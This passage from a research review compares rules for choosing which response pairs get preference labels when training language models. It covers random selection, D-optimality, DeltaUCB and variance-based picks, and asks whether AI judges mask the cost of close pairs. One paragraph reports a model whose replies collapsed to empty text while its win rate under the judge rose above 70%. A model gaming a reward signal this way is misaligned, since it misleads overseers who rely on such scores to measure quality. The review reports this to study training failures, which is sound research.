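| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |
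| Skywork | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |

Random selection and the active rule each won six of the 12 comparisons. The active rule's three large leads, of 18 to 23 points, came in settings where some runs with random selection collapsed. In those settings, random selection cut accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 to 12 points on average, while the active rule left it almost unchanged. Two of these settings used Gemma-2B, which Oh and colleagues single out as prone to collapse, but the third used Llama-3.2-3B. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection won all three comparisons, once by 19 points.

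A high win rate can also hide a collapse in the model's replies. In one example with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average reply length fell from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate under that judge rose above 70%.

The active rule took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. This is a strong objection to the rule when an AI judge supplies labels within seconds. The extra three minutes would matter much less if people had to read and compare long answers in every cycle, so for human raters the lack of a consistent gain is the more serious objection.

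Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger benefit. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt. They then chose the pair whose predicted preference varied most across an ensemble of 100 reward predictions. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the chosen pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, while the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are near-copies.

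With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched an offline method that used 200,000. But the offline method collected all its comparisons on answers from the original model, so the tenfold reduction includes the benefit of comparing new answers from an improving model. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that updated the model continually but chose two of the 16 answers at random. It did much better than the offline method, and choosing by variance improved on it further. They project a thousandfold reduction at one million choices, which requires extrapolating the offline curve to a billion choices, 5,000 times the number of training prompts.

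Their method shows the rater uncertain pairs but trains the language model partly on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. This resembles the mixture suggested by the running example, with human labels for questions like C and predicted labels for clear contrasts like B. Using different pairs for the rater and the language model may also explain why choosing by uncertainty worked here but failed with DPO in ActiveUltraFeedback, where the language model learned only from the chosen pairs.

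Asghari and colleagues also saw earlier online methods collapse. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the language model. The same change might not work with the different training method that Oh and colleagues used, but a similar fix would take much less computation than active selection.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares the tests on the features most likely to explain their different results.

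| Test | Source of the answers | Source of the labels | Rule | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | recorded summaries | recorded human choices | entropy, variance, Thompson sampling | no significant gain |
| Muldrew and colleagues | the model in training | GPT-4 | widest implied gap | gain of 1 to 6 points |
| Shen and colleagues | one fixed model at a time | reward models | D-optimality | better and steadier |
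| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | AI judge | widest plausible gap | large gain with DPO, little with reward models |
| Oh and colleagues | the model in training | reward models and GPT-5 | uncertain prompts, then widest implied gap | no consistent gain |
| Asghari and colleagues | the model in training | simulated noisy choices | greatest variance | gain on top of online learning |

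The candidate pool probably explains much of the contrast between the results of Melikidze and colleagues and those of Oh and colleagues, since both tested rules that favor wide gaps. Such rules can succeed only if the pool contains wide gaps. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS did much worse. With only the five largest and five smallest models, it did nearly as well as with all 30. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, all the answers to a prompt came from the same model, so many of the widest predicted gaps may have been prediction errors.

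Oh and colleagues think the explanation is instead that modern models learn so much in pretraining that any reasonable sample of their answers is informative enough. Their experiments can't distinguish this explanation from an effect of the pool or the rule. They tested only one active rule, so their result isn't evidence against D-optimality. They also leave open whether the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

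Different goals help explain why double Thompson sampling did well in the 2024 work and poorly in ActiveUltraFeedback. According to Asghari and colleagues, the 2024 work kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. Double Thompson sampling compares strong answers with each other, which suits a reward model that has to find the best answer. A reward model that must also identify bad answers has to be trained on some, and DPO needs contrast between the two answers in a pair.

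The goal also matters for rules that choose pairs with a wide predicted gap. When Shen and colleagues measured how well a reward model ranks answers, maximum predicted difference did worse than D-optimality. Muldrew and colleagues found maximum predicted difference useful for DPO, and the related DeltaUCB had its clearest advantage with DPO too. None of these studies compared D-optimality with DeltaUCB on the same pool, so the results don't show which is better.

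### Whether AI judges hide the cost of close pairs

Researchers tend to choose AI judges that give firm and consistent answers. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 because it gave the same label twice on more than 90% of 50 test pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Melikidze and colleagues averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of asking for a whole number. This reduced the share of ties from 14.7% to zero.

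Finer scores turned the judge's ties into firm labels but didn't make it much better at naming the winner. By the definitions Melikidze and colleagues use, agreement with the dataset's recorded preferences rose by 1.3 percentage points, while disagreement rose by about 13.

If a judge this consistent always picks the answer it scores higher, one label settles the order of a pair with a true gap of 0.1. Bradley–Terry raters would need about 1,600 labels for the same pair. Entropy sampling seeks out such close pairs, so it has an advantage in these tests that it would lose with people.

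In ActiveUltraFeedback, the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair differ by an average of 0.27 points with double Thompson sampling, 0.96 with random selection and 2.59 with DeltaUCB. If one point on the judge's scale were worth one unit of reward, people would agree with the judge roughly 57%, 72% and 93% of the time on pairs with these gaps. Noise in human ratings would then affect DeltaUCB's labels least, so tests with AI judges may understate its advantage over random selection.

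But an AI judge can probably label the pairs with the widest gaps without human help. People are most useful where their preferences differ from the judge's, and this judge agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. A test where the AI judge supplies every label can't show which rule finds those differences.

Simulated noise solves part of the problem. Asghari and colleagues drew each choice at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, so the two options in a close pair were almost equally likely to be chosen. But their simulated raters made only the kind of mistakes that the reward model assumes. They had no lapses of attention, and they all had the same tastes.

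Active selection has had mixed results on recorded human choices. Gleave and Irving found no gain, and neither did Zhou and Biyik with crowd workers' labels, but Zhao and Jun's greedy rule beat random selection. On PRISM, Liu, Shi and Sun found that choosing pairs helped only when they chose the raters too. With recorded data, a rule can choose only from pairs that someone else selected. These pairs often have a single label each, so researchers can't easily tell a careless mistake from an unusual taste.

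Text classification offers indirect evidence about real annotators. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) compared selection rules on several text collections, including 1,000 scientific sentences, each labelled by five people. Rules that allow for imperfect annotators generally did better than those that assume every label is correct. This supports modelling rater errors when choosing comparisons, although two people can disagree about which answer is better without either being wrong.

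None of these language-model experiments collected new human ratings of the chosen pairs, so they can't show how long people take to judge close pairs or how often they change their minds. A direct test would choose pairs from the same pool at random, by D-optimality and by DeltaUCB, then record how long people take to judge each pair and ask them about some pairs twice.
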